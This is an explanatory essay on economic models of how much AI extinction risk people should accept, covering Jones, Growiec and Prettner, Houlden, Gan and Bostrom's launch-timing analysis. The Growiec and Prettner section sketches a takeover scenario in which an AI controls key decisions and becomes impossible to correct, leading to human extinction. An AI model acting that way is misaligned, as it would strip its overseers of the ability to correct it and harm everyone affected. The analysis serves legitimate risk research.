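Suppose 10,000 people would each give up $1,000 to remove a one-in-10,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks, not what they would pay to escape certain death. US government agencies use a value of about $10 million when they set safety policy.

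Jones spreads the $10 million value of a life over the 40 more years a 40-year-old American might live, which gives $250,000 per year of life. He puts average US consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. He calls this ratio v.

The ratio is evidence about the baseline, because it is high when people value being alive and would gain little from another dollar. But unlike a ladder score, it comes from choices about risk, so the circularity problem partly returns. The problem is less serious for Jones because he infers v from choices about tiny risks and then applies it to an enormous one.

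### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's first model, a planner chooses how long to run an advanced AI on behalf of a population of identical people. Each year raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ (delta) of killing everyone. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and if people survive, their consumption then stays constant forever.

Let u(c) be the utility of living with consumption c, and set the utility of death at zero. One more year of AI has an expected cost of δ × u(c). It also adds g × c to consumption, and each extra dollar adds u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. The planner should stop when the cost equals the benefit:

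δ × u(c) = g × c × u′(c), or u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/δ.

The left side of the second equation is v. Dividing the utility of a year of life by the utility of one more dollar gives the year's value in dollars, and dividing that by c gives its value in years of consumption. Population size and discounting of the future cancel because they scale the cost and the benefit equally.

The planner therefore runs the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption. With growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk, the planner runs it until v rises from 6 to 10. At a 2% annual risk, the threshold is 5, which Americans have already passed, so the planner never switches the AI on.

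Jones says he made up both values of δ. He also chose a generous g, since the US economy has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years. In his later essay *AI and Our Economic Future*, he considers faster growth distinctly possible but expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. Slower growth would justify less risk, because each percentage point of annual risk must bring more than six points of growth to be worth taking. At 5% growth and 1% risk, the planner would again leave the AI off.

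### How fast returns diminish

How long it takes v to get from 6 to 10 depends on the shape of u(c). Jones uses CRRA utility, a standard family of curves whose name stands for constant relative risk aversion:

u(c) = a + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or a + log c when γ = 1.

The number γ (gamma) sets how fast returns diminish. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of another dollar falls by about γ%. The constant *a* fixes how good life is compared with death, and Jones chooses it so that *v* equals 6 at today's average US consumption.

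With γ = 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. Utility has no ceiling, because consumption can always double again. With γ = 2, the formula becomes u(c) = a − 1/c, and each doubling adds half as much utility as the one before. Utility then approaches a as consumption grows but never reaches it. Utility has a ceiling like this for every γ above 1.

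In units where average US consumption is 1, the calibration for γ = 2 gives a = 7. The average American therefore has a utility of 7 − 1 = 6, which is six sevenths of the 7 that unlimited wealth could provide. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) gives the intuition that people who own several televisions and phones need more years to enjoy them rather than another television or phone.

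These curves lead to very different decisions. With log utility, v rises from 6 to 10 only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of extinction over those years is 33%. With γ = 2, v equals 7c − 1, so it reaches 10 when consumption is just 57% higher. The planner stops after four and a half years and accepts a risk of 4%. Much faster growth hardly changes the decision with γ = 2. At 30% a year, the planner would run the AI for five years and accept a risk of just under 5%.

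Jones's second model replaces the yearly choice with a single gamble like the one in the break-even formula. Adopting AI brings a one-off risk of extinction and, if people survive, permanently raises consumption growth above the 2% a year it would be without AI. In the most extreme version, survival brings an economic singularity in which consumption immediately becomes infinite.

| Gamma | Years of AI, at 1% risk a year | Total risk accepted | One-off risk accepted for 10% growth | One-off risk accepted for infinite consumption |
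|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the last two columns) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 2.6% |

At γ = 1 exactly, the last figure in the top row would be 100%. Any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking, an implication Jones finds unappealing. With γ = 3, by contrast, infinite wealth is not worth a 3% risk. (All these figures assume that AI leaves death rates alone. The cut-offs are far higher if it also lengthens life.)

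With γ = 2, U = 7, B = 6 and D = 0, the break-even formula gives a cut-off of (7 − 6)/7, or 14%. This assumes that consumption would stay at today's level without AI. In Jones's model, people get richer without AI too, so they move towards the same ceiling, but more slowly. At the discount rate he uses, this ordinary growth halves the cut-off for γ = 2 to 7.1%. For γ = 3, it reduces the cut-off by two thirds, from 7.7% to 2.6%.

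The ladder gives a higher break-even risk for Americans. Their average score of 6.82 implies a risk of 32% if the neutral point is 0, and 40% if it is 2. The two methods need not conflict, because they assume different gains. A life at 10 presumably includes good health and good company, while Jones's singularity provides only unlimited goods.

The ceiling may be too low, according to an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that Houlden (2024) reports in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, a post extending Jones's work. Someone with infinite wealth today can probably live better than someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago, because many of today's medicines, foods and electronics didn't exist then. New products might therefore raise the ceiling, and inventing them is much of what people hope superintelligence will do. If success raised the ceiling from 7 to 10,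 the break-even risk in the frozen-baseline calculation would rise from 14% to 40%. Most of Jones's caution at high γ depends on the assumption that the best life money can buy will stay about as good as it is now.

### One curve, different incomes

Jones observes that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people. He explains in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's SIEPR, that an extra thousand dollars is worth more to someone who has little. The following table uses his formula to put numbers on this, but is not from his paper. It applies v = 7c − 1 to people who differ only in how much they consume now, with 10% growth and a 1% annual risk.

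| Present consumption | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Years of AI | Total risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 0.75 | 18.4 | 17% |
| $20,000 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 11% |
| $40,000 (US average) | 6 | 4.5 | 4% |
| $80,000 | 13 | 0 | 0% |

These people agree about the facts and have the same utility function. They all want to stop the AI at the same standard of living, about $63,000 a year, where v reaches 10. They accept different risks only because they start at different standards of living. The person on $80,000 is already above the stopping point and wants no AI at all.

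If the AI were twice as dangerous, at 2% a year, the average American would refuse to run it. The person on $10,000 would still run it for 12 years, and the total risk they accept would rise from 17% to 22%, because the shorter run would not fully offset the higher annual risk.

A low baseline can therefore explain a difference of 17 percentage points here, but the curvature of utility can explain more. Moving from γ = 2 to log utility raises the average American's acceptable risk from 4% to 33%, and with log utility even the person on $80,000 would accept 28%. Two people with the same opinion of present life may therefore disagree about a gamble for wealth because they disagree about whether a fifth doubling of income is worth anything.

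### Where the curve goes wrong

The table's first row is questionable because it values a year of life at 0.75 years of consumption. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's reason why v should not fall below 1, which is that a person would surely give up a year's consumption to be alive to consume it. With γ = 2, v drops below 1 for anyone consuming less than about $11,400 a year.

The problem gets worse at lower levels of consumption. Since u(c) = 7 − 1/c, utility reaches zero at one seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Below this, the formula implies that life is worse than death. The threshold is roughly $16 a day, nearly twice the World Bank's $8.30 line, below which almost half of humanity lives. Someone living on $8.30 a day would have a utility of −6.2, about as far below zero as the average American's is above it. With γ = 3, the threshold rises to $11,100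 a year.

This is an absurd description of billions of people who work hard to keep themselves and their children alive. It also conflicts with the survey answers from Ghana and Kenya, which put the neutral point well below even Afghanistan's average ladder score.

The error comes from extrapolating too far from one American estimate, the value of a statistical life. That estimate fixes only how far utility at $40,000 is above death, relative to the slope of the curve there. The choice of γ then determines the rest of the curve, including the point where utility falls to zero, which nobody measured by asking poor people whether their lives were worth living.

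Jones's results for the average American can hold despite this objection, because they use only the part of the curve above $40,000. Suppose γ is 2 above that level but 1.25 below it. The lower part is then u(c) = 10 − 4/c^(1/4), which matches the upper part's height and slope at $40,000. Utility now reaches zero at about $1,000 a year, just under the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3.00 a day.

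The repaired curve does not change the risks in the table. Each person still stops at $63,000, and how long that takes depends only on where they start. The baseline effect in Jones's first model therefore does not depend on treating poor people's lives as worthless. The repair does change the results for a one-off gamble, because that gamble compares success with the whole value of present life. If the gamble is for infinite consumption and the baseline does not grow, the repair lowers the break-even risk from 57% to 38% for someone on $10,000. For someone on $8.30 a day, the break-even risk falls from 189%, which would mean accepting even certain extinction, to 66%.

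Using a single γ for rich and poor means giving up most of Jones's caution. With γ at 1.25 for everyone, v stays at 6 for the average American and the zero stays near $1,000, but the average American accepts a 13% risk in the first model, and the cut-off for infinite consumption rises from 7% to 32%. The people on $10,000 and $80,000 accept 24% and 6% respectively, so the gap between rich and poor is about as wide as before.

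The gap would vanish if people in every country valued a year of life at six times their *own* consumption and the planner calibrated a separate curve for each country. Everyone would then accept the same 4% risk. The prediction that poor people should accept more risk holds only if v rises with income, which we cannot determine from a figure for average Americans.

### A much more cautious estimate

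Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach far stricter conclusions with the same family of curves. They study transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people, and map its possible outcomes as a series of branches, starting with whether it arrives and whether it takes over the important decisions. If it does take over, its goals may conflict with human flourishing from the start, which leads to immediate doom, or they may be good at first but impossible to correct when circumstances change, which leads to doom after a delay. Giving every branch a probability of one half results in a 19% chance of doom.

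The economists then ask what a benevolent planner would tolerate at values of γ from 0.7 to 2 (they call it θ). Their preferred case has γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth after a successful takeover. In that case the planner accepts:

- an immediate one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28%;
- certain extinction, but only if it comes at least 196 years after the takeover;
- a risk of at most 1.2% that the AI proves uncorrectable and kills everyone after 50 years, if the immediate risk is 0.003%.

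If the risk keeps rising as consumption grows, the planner never builds the AI. If the risk is one-off, the planner accepts up to 45% with log utility and any risk below 100% with γ = 0.7.

The 0.28% is far below the roughly 5% that Jones's planner with γ = 2 accepts for 10% growth, even though that planner has faster diminishing returns. Most of the difference comes from the utility scale. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence minimum, which avoids implying that half of humanity would be better off dead. But their published cut-offs imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. This looks like annual consumption in dollars, measured against a minimum of one dollar a year.

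On such a scale, people today are already at 99.5% of the ceiling when γ = 1.5, so success can add almost nothing to their welfare. The scale also implies that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones, and Americans don't behave as if that were true. If the minimum is instead one sixteenth of present consumption, v falls to 6, and the tolerable risk in their preferred case rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

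Jones's curve with γ = 2 values poor lives too low, and Growiec and Prettner's puts average lives too close to perfect. Both problems arise because the evidence for the curve's shape comes from choices about money, but the curve is used to value all of life, including the parts that have little to do with money.

Growiec and Prettner warn that CRRA utility uses the same number, γ, to describe how a person spreads spending over a lifetime and to determine how much extinction risk humanity should accept. They see no obvious reason why one number should fit both, call the subject "uncharted territory" and ask readers to treat the results with caution. Their broad finding, that the acceptable risk differs enormously between values of γ below 1 and above 1, is much more reliable than any of the individual percentages.

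### Growth without AI, and safer AI later

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when the AI is turned off. Houlden instead assumes that it grows 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With nearly logarithmic utility, the best choice is then to run the AI for 15 years instead of 37. With γ = 2 or 3, the planner never runs it, so the 4% risk in the table falls to zero. The planner uses the AI less because it adds only eight percentage points of growth instead of ten, and because it endangers a future in which people would have become richer anyway.

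Houlden also asks whether pausing while researchers make the AI safer would raise welfare. In this version, the AI brings 30% growth, and a six-month pause cuts its annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause raised welfare only when returns diminished slowly and either the discount rate was low or the cut in risk was the larger one. The gains reached 3.27% of the value of the future, and the losses in other cases were around 0.4%.

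Houlden's original results for a planner who can choose how long to pause were partly wrong in suggesting that people with quickly diminishing returns should not pause at all. In August 2025 Houlden reported that the code had returned local rather than global optima, and that a corrected version found worthwhile pauses the original had missed.

The correction makes sense, because people whose welfare is already near its ceiling lose little by waiting. In Jones's one-off gamble with γ = 2, infinite consumption as the prize and a 5% risk of extinction, waiting a year is worthwhile if it brings the risk below about 4.8%. Diminishing returns therefore weaken the case for hurrying as well as the case for accepting a risk, at least while wealth is the only prize.

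Nobody knows how quickly a pause would reduce the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of research improves safety. Gan models an AI company that first devotes all its computing power to safety research and then resumes development. In one scenario, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 8% figure depends on the assumption that research is just productive enough for the plan to meet both a limit on monthly risk and a limit on delay. If research is less productive, the plan cannot meet both limits.

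### Paying to improve the odds

A planner can also spend money to lower the risk. Someone who would accept a 4% chance of extinction would still prefer 3%. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build the AI and asks what they should pay to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person. He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%.

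The formal model also requires an assumption about how well spending reduces the risk. In the main case, a 1% risk arrives after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of it, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter. Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1% of GDP. In a third of them it is zero, because the risk is tiny or spending barely reduces it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's practical conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

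However, the main result seems to depend on counting ten years of lower consumption as one. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. Jones values a remaining life, after discounting, at about 120 years of consumption, so that reduction is worth only 0.4 years. If all ten years are counted, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk is zero in the main case, and spending becomes worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%. At a 10% risk like Hubinger's, the best policy is again to spend 15.8% of GDP a year.

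The argument for heavy spending is therefore strong for people who take the higher risk estimates seriously, but weaker than Jones suggests for people who think the risk is 1%. People in the second group might still favour some spending if the first projects were unusually effective, or if they cared about future generations, whom the main case leaves out.

Growiec and Prettner get even larger numbers. With log utility, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Even with this sacrifice, consumption would return to its present level within seven years and keep growing, because the economy in their model grows at 30% a year.

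The 2025 paper also shows how much the inputs matter. It keeps the $10 million but puts average US consumption at $56,000 instead of $40,000, which lowers the value of a year of life from six years of consumption to about four and a half. In the earlier model with γ = 2, that change alone raises the risk the average American would accept from 4% to 7%, and the most they would accept for infinite consumption from 7% to 9%. It also raises the consumption level below which life is worse than death under the formula to about $10,000 a year.

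## What longer life is worth, and when to launch

Jones is cautious about accepting risk for greater wealth because the value of wealth has a ceiling, but that ceiling does not apply to extra years of life. A second century at the same standard of living is worth about as much as the first. Lower ordinary mortality also offsets extinction risk directly, because both are, as he puts it, "in the same units". If extinction risk from an AI adds 0.3 percentage points to everyone's yearly chance of dying, but new medicines it makes possible remove 0.5 points, each person is safer with the AI than without it, whatever the value of γ.

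### Halving the death rate

Without AI, people in Jones's one-off gamble have a 1% chance of dying each year, so their life expectancy is 100 years. He compares a successful AI that leaves this rate unchanged with one that halves it, raising life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest extinction risk his planner would accept.

| Gamma | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
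|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Most of the jump from 4.9% to 29% comes from longer life rather than higher consumption. The planner discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the death rate, which AI cuts from 1% to 0.5%. A life of constant utility is therefore worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years without AI and 1/(0.01 + 0.005) = 67 years with it. The break-even formula then gives (67 − 50)/67, or 25%, and faster growth adds a few points. The curvature of utility mattered a lot when wealth was the only gain, but it hardly matters here once γ is 2 or more.

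A more patient planner accepts more risk for longer life. Jones tries a discount rate so low that a constant stream of utility is worth eleven times as much with AI as without it. For γ = 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%. If AI brings no medical gains, the same discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3%, because the planner places more value on the future that a catastrophe would destroy.

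The 91% depends partly on population growth. Jones's planner counts people born later, and Jones holds the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In his simpler example, the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling lifespans then doubles the population, so a utilitarian would accept a risk of up to 50%.

### An operation on a dying patient

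Longer life is central to Bostrom's argument. In his surgery analogy, the patient's advanced heart disease represents the 170,000 deaths that occur every day.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it. Bostrom gets this figure by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73, and rounding. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for about 1,400 more years on average, because accidents and other remaining dangers would eventually kill them. Launching raises life expectancy if

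(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, or p < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

The general rule follows from the break-even formula. If the chance of dying each year stays constant at m, life expectancy is 1/m. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates without and with superintelligence, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life in each case. The baseline is then worth B = q₀/m₀, success is worth U = q₁/m₁, and doom is worth zero. The break-even risk 1 − B/U becomes

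p* = 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀).

| Years left after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

With 1,400 years at stake, a person's view of present life changes the break-even risk by only a percentage point or two. That view matters much more if success adds only 20 years. Bostrom regards 1,400 years as conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents or let people back up their minds. Even the 33% in the bottom row is well above Hubinger's 10%, so a person who cares only about the length of their own life doesn't need to believe in near-immortality to accept odds like his.

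### Discounting future years

In the 97% figure, a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. Bostrom also considers people with a pure time preference, who care less about later years simply because they are later. He accounts separately for the chance of dying before then. At his medium rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year now.

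With a discount rate ρ, each year's value shrinks through both mortality (m) and discounting, so a lifetime is worth 1/(m + ρ) years instead of 1/m. At a 3% discount rate, the baseline is worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03) = 18.2 years and success is worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03) = 32.6 years. The break-even risk drops from 97% to 44%. If life after success is twice as good, the value of success, U, doubles to 65.1 and the break-even risk rises to 72%.

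| Discount rate | Same quality of life | Twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | 99% |
| 1.5% | 61% | 80% |
| 3% | 44% | 72% |
| 5% | 32% | 66% |

Discounting therefore also limits how much extra years of life can be worth. At 3%, an endless life is worth only 1/0.03, or 33 years, and raises the break-even risk from 44% to 45%. Extra centuries then add almost nothing, and the quality of present life matters again. If two people discount at 3%, but one thinks success would double the quality of life and the other thinks it would only lengthen life, their break-even risks differ by 28 percentage points.

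Nobody can determine the right discount rate by measurement. Most people are impatient to some degree, but a person offered 1,400 years might regret treating the later centuries as nearly worthless. The result also depends on assuming a constant death rate. If everyone without superintelligence lived for exactly 40 more years instead of facing a 2.5% risk of death every year, the baseline would be worth 23.3 discounted years, and the 44% would fall to 28%.

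### Diminishing returns to years

People may also value the thousandth extra year less than the first, even apart from its coming later. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, even with an extra year or $10,000 added to the offer. He models this aversion with the same CRRA family of utility functions that Jones uses, applied to years of life instead of consumption. Health economists who ask people to choose between lifespans typically find values of γ between 0.15 and 0.35, and Bostrom uses 0.26.

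Since γ is below 1, this curve has no upper limit, and it lowers the break-even risk only modestly. The utility of a life grows with its length to the power 0.74, so the break-even risk for 1,400 years becomes 1 − (40/1,400)^0.74, or 93%. With a 3% discount rate and life twice as good after success, the curve lowers the break-even risk from 72% to 61%.

The same curve implies that people should accept a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining years. Many would surely refuse. For someone who would accept at most a 10% chance, the value of extra years diminishes much faster. On a curve from the same family, that person would accept only a 42% chance of death for 1,400 years, without any discounting. Also, the surveys behind Bostrom's value concern ordinary human lifespans, so applying it to 1,400 years extrapolates far beyond the evidence.

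Some people hold what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that living beyond about 70 adds little value. In an extreme version, a 30-year-old who can already count on reaching 70 would gain no valuable years from success, so only a better quality of life could justify a risk. If success doubled that quality, the break-even risk would be 50%. Bostrom rejects the view because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which successful medicine would presumably remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but not of how much anyone would value life after age 700.

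### Launching now or later

The 97% figure also assumes that people must either launch now or never launch. If safety research can make superintelligence less dangerous, people can wait for better odds, but some of them will die first. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk falls at a constant proportional rate r, so a risk that starts at p₀ is p₀e^(−rt) after t years. If the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year, r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

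Consider waiting a little longer when the current risk is p. Each year of delay brings a chance m₀ of dying before the launch, which would forfeit an expected (1 − p)/m₁ years of life. In return, the risk falls by rp, which is worth rp/m₁ years, and the person lives one more ordinary year. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the cost equals the benefit:

m₀(1 − p)/m₁ = rp/m₁ + 1.

Multiplying by m₁ and collecting the terms in p gives the risk at which to launch:

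p = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If the risk starts above this threshold, the best time to launch is when it has fallen that far:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the risk starts below the threshold, people should launch immediately. With no safety progress, r is zero and the threshold is again 97%. The following figures are for people with an average of 40 years left to live.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
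|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None |
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

The possibility of waiting changes the acceptable risk more than discounting does. Someone who would accept a 97% risk rather than never launch should wait if the risk is above 19% and falling by 10% a year. The best wait is longest when progress in reducing the risk is moderate. It is short when progress is very fast, because the risk soon becomes small, and when progress is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

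In the undiscounted model, improving life after success has little effect on this threshold. Even an infinitely good life raises it only from 18.6% to 19.2%, because almost all of the value already comes after launch and the main aim is to live to reach it. With a 3% discount rate, the quality of present life matters more. The threshold is 15% if success leaves the quality of life unchanged and 25% if success doubles it, and it approaches 34% as the quality of life after success increases without limit. Discounting therefore makes people more cautious if they expect success only to lengthen life, but more impatient if they expect it to make life much better, because delay postpones the improvement.

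### Old and young

The death rate m₀ differs greatly between people. The next table applies the formula to people with different numbers of years left, assuming the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

| Average years left | Yearly chance of dying | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.25% | 15.3 years | 10% |
| 40 | 2.5% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20 | 5% | 4.3 years | 32% |
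| 10 | 10% | 0.3 years | 48% |

People who agree about the danger, the pace of safety research and how good life is now could still want launch dates 15 years apart. A person with ten years left has less to lose than someone with decades left, even if they are enjoying those years. Someone who is sick, poor or miserable also has less to lose than a healthy and comfortable person of the same age. Bostrom concludes that the old and the badly off should generally prefer earlier dates, and that giving priority to the worse off would make the best date for the world earlier.

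However, the model makes most people too impatient because it spreads deaths evenly over time. Its yearly death rate of 2.5% would mean more than 200 million deaths a year worldwide, over three times the actual number. The average person has about 40 years left, but most of their risk of dying lies decades away, so a short delay leads to far fewer deaths than the model implies. With the actual global death rate of 0.77%, the threshold falls from 19% to 6%, and the best wait from a 50% risk rises from 9 years to about 20. The best wait would be a few years shorter than 20, because the people alive today would grow older while they waited and their death rate would rise. At the 0.77% rate, even a 10% risk like Hubinger's would justify waiting about four years, whereas launching at once is best in Bostrom's version.

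The constant-rate model distorts the results most for the young. A 20-year-old whose yearly chance of dying starts at 0.07% and doubles every ten years can expect to live about 59 more years. To maximise their own life expectancy, they should wait 26 years and launch at a risk of 3%. Under the constant-rate model, with the same life expectancy, they would wait only 12 or 13 years and launch at a risk of 13%. The conflict between generations is therefore greater than the table suggests.

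### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Safety research may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1, nobody has a system capable enough to launch, so researchers have to study weaker ones. In Phase 2, the system exists, and researchers can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. He expects a burst of progress at the start of Phase 2, followed by diminishing returns as researchers use up the easier ideas.

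In one of his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of Phase 2, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. With a 3% discount rate, γ at 0.26 and life twice as good after success, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, and 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%. Each pause ends exactly when the fall in risk slows. The 1.3-year pause removes nearly half the risk, so a risk that starts at 50% is still 26% at launch.

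Bostrom then lets the planner shorten Phase 1. Suppose it would normally last five years, with the risk falling by 5% a year from an initial 20% or 50%. The best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to skip all five years if possible and then pause for 1.3 years with the finished system. Waiting reduces the risk faster once researchers have that system to study.

The case for speed in Phase 1 depends on that early burst of progress, and Bostrom assumes the rates rather than estimating them from evidence. If having the finished system doesn't help much, rushing towards it gives up years of research for little benefit. The plan also requires that someone can pause at the right moment, so it is risky if nobody has arranged how to do that. Bostrom notes that the leading AI developer may be only a few months ahead of its rivals, which limits how long it can pause alone.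 Governments could impose a longer pause, but he worries that it might drive development into secret or military projects, or turn into a permanent ban. Hardware could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends.

Another version of the model adds safety tests. The planner does not know whether the risk starts at 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to the current risk. The planner launches earlier after good results and later after bad ones. In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If the middle stage of Phase 2 is more productive, testing instead shortens the wait by about two years and slightly raises the risk. Testing increases expected utility in every case, but by less than 4%. The gain is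 small partly because Bostrom assumes infrequent, crude tests that can usually identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

### If medicine improves anyway

Medical progress without superintelligence would mean people lose less by waiting. If it doubled everyone's remaining years from 40 to 80, the best wait in the simple timing model would rise from 9 years to 15. Bostrom uses the two-phase model to test a much larger change, a drop in the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as Phase 2 begins. He also tests a doubling of the death rate, which might happen if advanced AI led to new weapons or wars before anyone launched superintelligence.

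| Risk at the start of Phase 2 | Death rate unchanged | Death rate doubles | Death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 | Same fall, 1.5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |

If patient people could live long lives without superintelligence, they would lose most of their reason to hurry, but they would still launch it eventually because they also expect success to double their quality of life. Even the prospect of better medicine could justify waiting. Bostrom suggests that if people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to postpone superintelligence for 50 years, since most of them would still be alive to benefit.

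Critics complain that Bostrom never estimates how likely such progress is. His main results assume that death rates stay the same until the launch, which in effect gives a breakthrough no chance. Critics also argue that if a later superintelligence could revive people whose brains had been preserved, those people would lose much less by dying before the launch, and the case for hurrying would be weaker. Bostrom agrees that better preservation or longevity medicine would favour longer waits, but replies that research on ageing has been slow and that hardly anyone chooses preservation, even though current methods might already work. He adds that AI short of superintelligence could speed up medical research, which he takes as another reason to put any pause as late as possible.

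The reply supports a low but nonzero probability. A breakthrough in 30 years would save many of today's young people but few of today's old people, so it would widen the gap between their preferred launch dates as well as lengthen the average wait.

### Trading most lives for a few long ones

Bostrom notes in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch kills. One critic points out that the simplest model therefore treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that trade monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because it guarantees 250 million survivors who could have descendants. The critic argues that if the trade is unacceptable, the gamble must be too.

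Bostrom answers that the simplest model shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not whether the risk is acceptable. The model leaves out diminishing returns and the distribution of benefits, among other things. He adds that killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to continue, even if the numbers are the same. The lottery would also produce extremely unequal outcomes, and some egalitarians would object to that even if everyone had faced the same chances.

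These replies answer the charge that the paper endorses a 97% risk, but the objection also applies at lower risks. A launch with a 19% risk of extinction has the same life expectancy as one that kills 1.6 billion people and gives the rest long lives. The appeal to equality is also weak, since one of the gamble's equal outcomes is that everyone dies. Jones faces the same problem, because his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people feel the two are different, and that treating extinction as worse would lower his cut-offs.

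Bostrom's model also assumes that everyone benefits if the launch succeeds. With a 3% discount rate and no change in quality of life, the break-even risk falls from 44% to 28% if only half of humanity receives the longer lives and the rest live as they would have anyway. Some critics add that a failed launch could leave people alive in conditions worse than death. If doom were worth −10 discounted years on average instead of zero, the break-even risk would fall from 44% to 34%.

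### What existing people want

A person-affecting view can count more than each person's own years of life. Existing people also want their children to live well and humanity to continue, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Haggstrom objects to ignoring these wishes. He expects that the average person, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, would think the question was crazy rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He considers it paternalistic to overrule such people on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests.

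Bostrom discusses concern for other people, but only for those alive now. Old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and young people may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake, so he expects the two effects to roughly cancel. He responds to the wish to understand the world by saying that most people already live among devices they can't explain, and that AI might explain things better. He leaves the wish for humanity's survival to a separate analysis, which he has not written.

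That omission matters because even a modest concern for the future changes the best launch date considerably. Suppose people with 40 years left would give up 10% of the life expectancy they could get by launching on the date that is best for them, to make humanity safer. If the risk of extinction starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they could wait almost 20 years instead of 9, and launch at a risk of 6% instead of 19%.

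Supporters doubt that people care so much about posterity. They point out that birth rates are falling, politicians mostly argue about people alive today, and governments have been slow to act on climate change. But people can have few children, or vote for cheap fuel, and still care whether anyone is alive in 200 years.

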